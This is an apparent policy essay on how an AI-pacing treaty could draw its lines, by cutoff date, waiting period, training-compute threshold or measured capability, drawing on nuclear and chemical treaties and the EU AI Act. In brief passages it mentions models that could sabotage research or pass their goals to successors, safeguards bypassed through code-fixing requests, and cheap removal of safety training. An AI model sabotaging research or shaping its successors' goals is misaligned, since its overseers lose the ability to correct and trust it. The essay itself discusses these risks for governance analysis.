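If the cutoff date has already passed, nobody can rush to meet it. The August 1967 joint draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a government that tested its first bomb after reading the draft would not have gained that status.

Announcing a cutoff date in advance gives companies a reason to speed up the development that the agreement is supposed to control. Suppose negotiators declared in January that any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by December 31 could go on training at that scale, and that nobody else could ever start. A company planning such a run for the following spring would want to bring it forward, rent extra chips and cut short its safety testing, because finishing even a day late would permanently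 bar it from training at that scale.

Nuclear testing offers some evidence that governments rush to act before a deadline. In 1995 they agreed to aim for a complete test ban by the end of 1996. France then ended a three-year pause, exploded six devices in the Pacific in under five months, and stopped. China kept testing until about two months before the ban opened for signature.

If everyone expects a cutoff, it could cause a rush even before the date is named. Governments could see from 1965 that a cutoff was likely, because of the blank in the US draft, though no new country tested in time. AI companies can move faster than a nuclear programme. Negotiators could reduce the temptation to rush by declaring on the first day of talks that any cutoff would fall before that day. Finance ministries do something similar when they make a tax change effective from the moment they announce it. But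 a company that narrowly missed the date would reasonably complain that it had no warning.

A closed class also makes the law very certain. Everyone has known since 1968 who the five nuclear-weapon states are, and no court or committee has to update the list. But nine states now have nuclear weapons, so the list no longer matches the facts.

The first clear mismatch came with India's nuclear test, more than seven years after the cutoff. In AI, a mismatch could come much sooner. AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China stayed outside an agreement, a list of the leading developers might therefore be wrong within about a year.

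The list could also be odd from the start. According to Epoch AI's estimates, a treaty with a line at 10²⁶ FLOP and a cutoff in May 2026 would have permanently privileged OpenAI and xAI while restricting Google and Anthropic.

The dates in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 cause less trouble because they classify weapons rather than states. The convention classes chemical weapons as old if they date from before 1925, or if they date from 1925 to 1946 and have decayed too far to be usable. A shell from 1940 that is still usable therefore counts as an ordinary chemical weapon. Members dispose of pre-1925 weapons as toxic waste, under simpler rules than for modern stocks. The same dates apply to every member, so no state gains a right to keep chemical weapons. An AI agreement could treat old models similarly.

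### Finding a substitute for the explosion

A nuclear test happens at a definite moment, is hard to fake, and shows that the bomb works. It is difficult to find an event in AI development with all three advantages.

Finishing a training run is the closest equivalent to building a nuclear bomb. But developers save many copies of a model along the way and often add further training for months, so a company could choose whichever copy suited its claim about when it finished. Outsiders might notice that a data centre was using a lot of electricity, but they couldn't tell from this which model it was training or when the run ended.

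A public release has a clear date that many people can confirm. But it depends on a company's willingness to sell a model as well as its ability to build one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If the cutoff fell during such a pause, a cautious company might miss it while a less careful rival qualified. And if companies knew the date in advance, they would have a reason to release models before they finished checking them.

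*A test result* shows capability most directly, as the explosion did. But a suitable test must have existed by the cutoff, and someone trustworthy must have run it. Companies might also train their models on the answers, because a high score would earn them a privilege.

Unreleased models, like the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face breach, make a fixed date harder to apply. Shaker's hypothetical secret test would be a common problem in AI. A company could finish training an internal model after the signing and claim that it had done so before the cutoff, and its rivals would struggle to prove otherwise. If being on the list brought duties instead of privileges, a company could also hide a model it already had, much as Israel keeps its arsenal undeclared.

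Developers could help show when a model existed by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone with the file can compute, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Publishing it shows that the file existed by that day without revealing the model. This works only for dates after developers adopt the practice. A cutoff in the past prevents a race to finish models before the deadline, but enforcing it depends on whatever records companies kept.

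### Mergers, splits and departures

Companies merge and break up far more often than states do. If xAI had held a privilege under a fixed-date cutoff when it became part of SpaceX, the agreement would have had to specify whether SpaceX inherited the privilege and, if so, whether it covered only xAI's old laboratory or every chip SpaceX owned.

During the nuclear negotiations, West German officials wanted to know whether a future European union could inherit the British and French weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Washington favoured an interpretation that would allow this, though apparently under a demanding condition. Timerbaev quotes a 1966 message in which William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, said a European nuclear force would be possible only after full political federation, with an existing nuclear power as a member. If a similar condition applied to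 companies, a fully merged company could inherit its predecessor's status, but a joint venture or research partnership could not.

A merger could still extend the privilege to more chips without adding a company to the list. A privileged company might buy three restricted rivals and run all their chips under its own status. To prevent this, the agreement could limit the privilege to the computing power the company had before the merger.

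If a company splits, the Soviet precedent suggests that only one successor should keep its status. But Russia's position depended on the other three states giving up their claims, and competing companies may be less willing to do so. The agreement would need to settle this in advance, perhaps by requiring the company to name its successor before it splits.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and prohibits its other members from receiving them. An AI agreement could apply both prohibitions to model weights. The ban on receiving would matter more for weights than it does for nuclear weapons, because a company that sells a copy of its weights keeps the original and can sell another.

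Staff are the hardest to deal with. Suppose 900 of a privileged company's 1,000 researchers leave to found a start-up. The company keeps its right to train large models but has hardly anyone left to do it, and the start-up has no such right despite its expertise. An investor might then buy the old company just for its status and rehire the researchers. The privilege would become a licence that can be bought, no longer tied to who was ahead on the fixed date.

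### Dates that move

Drafters can use dates without creating a permanent class of restricted models by basing the restriction on each model's age. Under AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models that assist AI research, a model finished on January 1 becomes available for research on October 1.

Dario Amodei has proposed a shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for US legislation, including "speed limits" meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei says it may extend this. The difference may be because a company that waits alone risks losing ground to its rivals.

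The effect of a wait depends on how quickly each model can help to build the next. Suppose a developer always needs its newest model for this work. The wait then adds to the time between one generation and the next:

| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait | With a nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 4 months | 10 months |

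These figures are upper limits, because a real developer would keep using older models during the wait. But they show why AI Futures Project expects its rule to have the largest effect when progress is fastest and most dangerous. The group hopes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. AI has already begun to speed up its own development to some extent. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

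The nine-month rule would also probably give the public access to a model before the developer's own research teams, because the developer could sell it at once but could not yet use it for research. The group thinks this would help society respond. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Under either waiting period, the restriction applies to a model and ends automatically, so it does not create a permanent class of developers. Every developer's new models are restricted for the same length of time. Mergers and splits make no difference because companies have no status to inherit. Developers also have much less incentive to rush than under a fixed date, because finishing training a day late delays use of the model by only a day.

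A waiting period doesn't make competitors equal, though. A company that is six months ahead stays about six months ahead if everyone waits equally long. Newcomers may even be worse off for a while. An established developer has older models it can use immediately, but a start-up that has just finished its first model would have to wait nine months or rent an older one from a competitor. The start-up would have to wait even if its model was weaker than those its rivals were already using, because the rule depends only on a model's age.

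Auditors would have to judge what counts as helping AI research. A model that fixes payroll software clearly doesn't, but one that speeds up the software for serving customers may also make experiments cheaper. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if companies exploited them.

The auditors would also need a completion date for every model, whereas the nuclear treaty needed only one cutoff. A developer might take a model that finished training a year ago, train it heavily on new data and claim the old date, so the agreement would have to assign a new date after substantial further training. But honest developers would have a reason to register each model promptly, because registering late would only delay its use.

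## Drawing the line by training compute

A compute threshold classifies models by how much arithmetic their training took, rather than by when they finished training, as a fixed date or a waiting period does. A developer can estimate that amount before renting any chips.

### Estimating compute from a model's size

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

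Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would total 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it.

The formula works well on real models. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same figure from the Austrian regulator RTR. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's line, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The chips performed only the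 lower amount of arithmetic, so a treaty that includes the formula should define N as the parameters used per token.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁵ in the same time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods. An auditor can use one to check the other, because a company that understates its data or model size would also have to explain how it used the remaining chip time.

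### What the thresholds trigger

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the first, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. The Commission says this much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not count, because it can only play chess. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be above it.

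The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, creates a presumption that the developer can contest. Article 51 of the AI Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that models above the threshold qualify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the procedure under Article 52. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model lacks the presumed capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it disagrees, they apply from when the model crossed the threshold, so it is risky for a developer to stop complying while it waits for an answer.

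The extra duties are to test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower thresholds and much stricter rules for runs that exceed them. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and a compute estimate. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though the agreement's technical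 body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

| Threshold | Rule | Consequence | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Prior approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU AI Act guidelines | Documentation and copyright duties | 3 days |
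| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of older models | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the ban below the level they expected to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025, with some margin for better algorithms. They chose the 10²² threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They estimate that sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach it at full speed. At the more realistic speed used above, the chips would take 18 days, so hobbyists are even less likely to cross the threshold by accident than the draft suggests.

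Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues' examples include DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at 5 × 10²⁴. All three are below the EU's higher threshold. Training a similar model from scratch would be illegal under the draft agreement, but in the EU a company would not even have to notify the Commission.

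Other proposals differ just as widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which specify thresholds. One would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷. Different readings of the evidence cannot easily explain a thousandfold range. Some drafters want to stop the development of more capable models now, while others would allow much more of it first.

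### Why drafters choose compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly. But before training a model, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do, and by the time anyone can test it, a dangerous model may already exist. Compute is one of the few relevant things a regulator can know before training starts.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that two people can agree on the amount of compute, that regulators can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies because they can't afford to reach it. The Commission likes that one number reflects both a model's size and the amount of data, though it calls compute an "imperfect proxy".

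Training on this scale is also easier to detect than running a finished model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Tens of thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find them far more easily than a few servers.

### How quickly capability gets cheaper

Based on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ after about 2.1 years.

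More recent estimates are mostly faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published in September, uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months from software alone, or about 6.3-fold a year. The tenfold fall would then take only 15 months. In February, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly it gets cheaper to match a capability that an earlier model has already reached. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Barnett also work.)

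These rates also affect how long a threshold can be enforced. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and 16 of them can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The last column of the table shows when that much compute would be enough for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 16 chips can do it within a year |
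|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 6.3-fold | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 1 year |

Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller groups of chips, and that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

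The estimates are rough because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach top scores on most tests, which leaves researchers with few data points. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which the paper calls quite unreliable, produced yearly rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. A drafter can be fairly confident that the threshold will become outdated within a few years, but not of exactly when.

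Progress may also not continue at this rate under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the biggest gains only appear in bigger training runs, a cap on the size of runs should slow algorithmic progress too. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper's conclusions about frontier models rely on extrapolating to 10²³.

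*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large runs, but suggests that developers with a fixed amount of compute might look for algorithms that suit small ones. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. A cap would give the industry's best-paid researchers the same incentive, so it seems unwise to rely on this progress slowing down. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would be much more intrusive than a limit on chips.

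### Other routes to capability

When the EU chose its threshold, developers spent most of their compute on pre-training, the first stage of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumed this would continue. That assumption has only partly held. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. An agreement with a threshold between the two models' compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted its more capable successor.

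Much of this later training is reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for correct answers), which developers use to produce reasoning models such as o1. Another Epoch AI analysis, from August 2025, found that on some tests reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer had.

Users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computation, such as by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem 100 times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with more computation when it answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. No existing compute threshold covers computation at the time of use.

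Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Someone could do it 50 million times before using as much compute as the EU's threshold allows for training. The price of reaching a given test score is also falling, by about five- to tenfold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Barnett argues, however, that if it takes an enormous amount of computation to make a weaker model dangerous, only large data centres could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

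Distillation lets a developer benefit from a stronger model that someone else trained. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. If this worked equally well at the frontier, a developer could distil a 10²⁶ FLOP model using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. DistilBERT is an old and simple model, so the saving may be different today. But Epoch AI thinks better data, including text written by other models, explains much of the recent progress in efficiency.

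### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

People who agree that a threshold is outdated may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹, and expected to lower both thresholds as algorithms improved. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany have pushed the EU to raise its threshold to spare their own companies.

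Both positions make sense, because the thresholds have different purposes. Article 51 targets the most advanced models of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 months, and a fixed threshold gradually covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

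Miotti's treaty aims to limit danger, and how dangerous a model is does not depend on how it compares with its rivals. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after ten better models have appeared, and by then more people can afford to train one like it. A compute threshold based on danger therefore has to fall over time.

An agreement should state which purpose its threshold serves before giving anyone the power to change it. Otherwise a government could propose a tenfold increase as a technical update and legalise the models that the agreement was supposed to prevent. If negotiators want to serve both purposes, they could use one threshold that rises with the frontier and triggers reporting duties, and another that falls as algorithms improve and triggers a ban.

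### What counts as training compute

Two honest developers can calculate different totals for the same model if only one counts the compute used to generate training data. Suppose the model discussed earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems and is then trained on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them takes 6 × 10²³. If only the training counts, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. If the generation counts too, the total is 1.16 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

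The AI Act mostly settles this case. Recital 111 includes computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Caputo doubts that "cumulative compute" easily covers the sources of capability in reasoning models. The phrase seems able to cover reinforcement learning before release, but much less able to cover the extra computation when customers use the model.

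Distillation makes it harder to decide what compute to count. Suppose a large model that uses a trillion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a small model with 30 billion parameters trains on them, which takes 1.8 × 10²³. Generating the data took over ten times as much compute as training on it. Counting both would be reasonable, but the small model's developer may have bought the text from a rival and not know how large the rival's model is. Counting the large model's own training as well would put many small models over the line, since so much training data now comes from AI. A treaty could require developers to name any model whose outputs they trained on, so that regulators could look more closely at small models trained on the outputs of the strongest ones.

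The number format matters too, because chips can perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers but doesn't explain how to count a run that uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't reduce its total by choosing a different format.

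### When a modified model counts as new

Someone who modifies an existing model benefits from all the compute used to train it. If an agreement counted that compute in full, a student who made a tiny adjustment to Llama 3 405B would immediately exceed the EU's threshold. If it left that compute out, a company could train the same model with another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. Anyone else becomes the provider of a new model if their modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The new provider normally has to document only the changes and the added data. But if the original carried systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's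 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the compute limit for developers who modify a model but cannot be expected to know how much compute the original took to train. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

This is simple, and it protects the many businesses that only adapt a model to their own needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so very few of these businesses will come near a third. But a modification can matter a great deal and still use far too little compute to count. Removing a model's safety training, for example, takes very little.

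The rule also has some odd results for large models. A third of Llama 3 405B's training compute is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rule is taken literally, a company could spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP modifying the model, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model, without becoming a provider. If the company could not know the original figure, its limit would be only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. And if one company added 30% and passed the result to another that added 30% more, neither would exceed the limit. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. That may be enough for a regulator with a permanent staff, but states that don't trust each other would find it harder to rely on such promises.

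Scher and colleagues would limit retraining of older models to 10²³ FLOP, whatever the size of the original. For gpt-oss-120B, this is 2% of the original compute, compared with 33% under the Commission's rule. A fixed number is easier to check and doesn't become more generous as models grow. However, the ban in Article IV applies to each training run, and neither it nor the definitions include a rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could argue that ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model were all legal. Counting all training since the agreement began, including training by previous owners, would close this gap if each modified model came with a record of its history.

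### Compute as a first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but think critics overlook the threshold's purpose. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as a filter that identifies models for closer examination, and they want a mechanism for updating it. *Beyond Training* takes a similar view, even though it is about what compute thresholds leave out.

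This is a good defence of a rule like the EU's, because if the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer only has to write to the Commission and perhaps run some tests. Caputo suspects the number will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives regulators with limited resources a definite cutoff.

The defence doesn't work for a ban. Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the technical body makes an exception, so there would usually be no model to examine. They have to argue instead that examination would come too late. Barnett points out that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone. Anyone who finds this persuasive will accept that the ban also stops some harmless models. That loss will seem very large to someone who expects the next generation of models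 to be manageable.

A filter can also miss dangerous models, and its defenders have a weaker answer to this problem. Closer examination helps only with models that regulators know they should examine. A distilled model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold, and the Commission could designate it individually only after noticing how capable it was. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would catch it, along with at least 200 other models, most of them probably harmless. The first examination would then have to be cheap enough to carry out on hundreds of models a year.

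## Drawing the line by measured capability or risk

An agreement could catch capable models that needed little training compute by testing what models can do, or by estimating how much danger each developer creates. There are three main versions, and each could be written as a short clause:

- A developer whose best model scores 205 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index must spend at least a quarter of its computing power on safety research.
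- A developer must not release a model that can break into an agreed test network without human help until inspectors have approved its safeguards.
- A developer must keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% in any month, as estimated by independent assessors.

A general index is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the least closely tied to harm. The risk estimate comes closest to what most drafters care about, but no existing tool measures that risk.

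### A score on a general index

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models. A single benchmark makes a poor long-term trigger for restrictions because, according to Epoch AI, models tend to reach top scores within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains.

The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

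expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores about 50% when the two are equal. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise around that point. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

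The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, the highest scores have risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The figure of 205 comes from a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). The post starts with a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost about $3–6 billion and may be the most damaging AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, had an ECI of 169. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion, roughly 120 to 230 times as much. If danger doubles every five points, a model would reach the Chernobyl level at an ECI of 203 to 208. The post bases the 25% share on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30%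 of capital costs.

The doubling is the weak step because it relies on a past relationship between the index and the length of software tasks that models can complete, and ptd admits that applying it to danger is inaccurate. The trigger would also come late, since AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. ptd concedes that asking for so little so close to that point "seems like a bad joke", but thinks companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent.

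The index is also less precise than a figure like 205 suggests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, and those five points equal the gap between ptd's trigger and the level it is meant to precede. A clause would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the central estimate or to one end of the interval.

Scores can also change after a model's release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, Fable 5.1 had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and ptd gives GPT-6 Astra 169, three points more than Lee. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, which probably explains the changes. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate. An agreement could give a developer a fixed period to comply after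 its score crosses the line, so that a recalculation doesn't immediately put it in breach.

A single overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. An overall threshold of 165 would have covered GPT-6 Astra and exempted Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering, which matters more than mathematics for automating AI research.

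Epoch AI's own work tasks are a harder test of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of the index. An earlier round used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests that benchmarks diverge from real work partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

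This is a small set of tasks from one organisation, and a model that is bad at drawing charts may still be very good at hacking. But the gap is large enough that a difference of one or two ECI points shouldn't decide which of two developers has expensive duties. The index is better suited to separating models whose scores are far apart.

### A pass mark for one dangerous ability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 uses a test of hacking ability to identify "covered frontier models" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Several agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold for designation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and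 the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model is covered.

Developers have no right to see the test, the pass mark or their own results. The agencies share assessments "as appropriate". A developer can use a voluntary framework to ask whether a model it is still building meets the designation.

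There is no appeal procedure either, and section 5(c) rules out any new right that a company could enforce against the government in court. This matters less because designation doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. The framework invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

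Most developers would not accept the same procedure if designation under a treaty blocked a model's release. A company could spend billions of dollars on a model without knowing what score would keep it off the market. Some secrecy is still reasonable, since developers could train models on published tasks and attackers could make use of them. A treaty could publish the type of task, the pass mark and the number of attempts, keep the tasks themselves secret, and let a developer contest its result before experts with security clearance.

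The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June shows why a hearing matters. Ten days after the order, the government restricted them through export controls without using the voluntary framework. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #173* that officials were worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix insecure code. According to the same post, older models could easily find the same weaknesses. If so, a hearing beforehand could have established whether Fable added any danger beyond that of existing models.

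Testing one ability at a time lets drafters match each duty to a specific danger. OpenAI's safety policy sets separate risk levels for each ability. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra and Sol both reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but only Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement. In an agreement using these levels, a clause on hacking would cover both models, and a clause on self-improvement would cover only Astra. The disadvantage is that the agreement would not cover dangers nobody thought to test for.

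### Thresholds for automated AI research

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a conditional version of pacing. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI-enabled harm, or serving customers.

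People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development could agree to this rule, as they could to the nine-month wait, because they would expect it never to apply. The institute leaves open whether the rule should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability a developer is working on.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA would test a model against a set of tasks. A threshold for automated research applies to what happens inside a company, so it can take effect even if the company never releases the model, but it requires much more information than testing a model does. Suppose the trigger were a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a roughly twofold speedup, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, so the actual speedup could be well below or well above the trigger.

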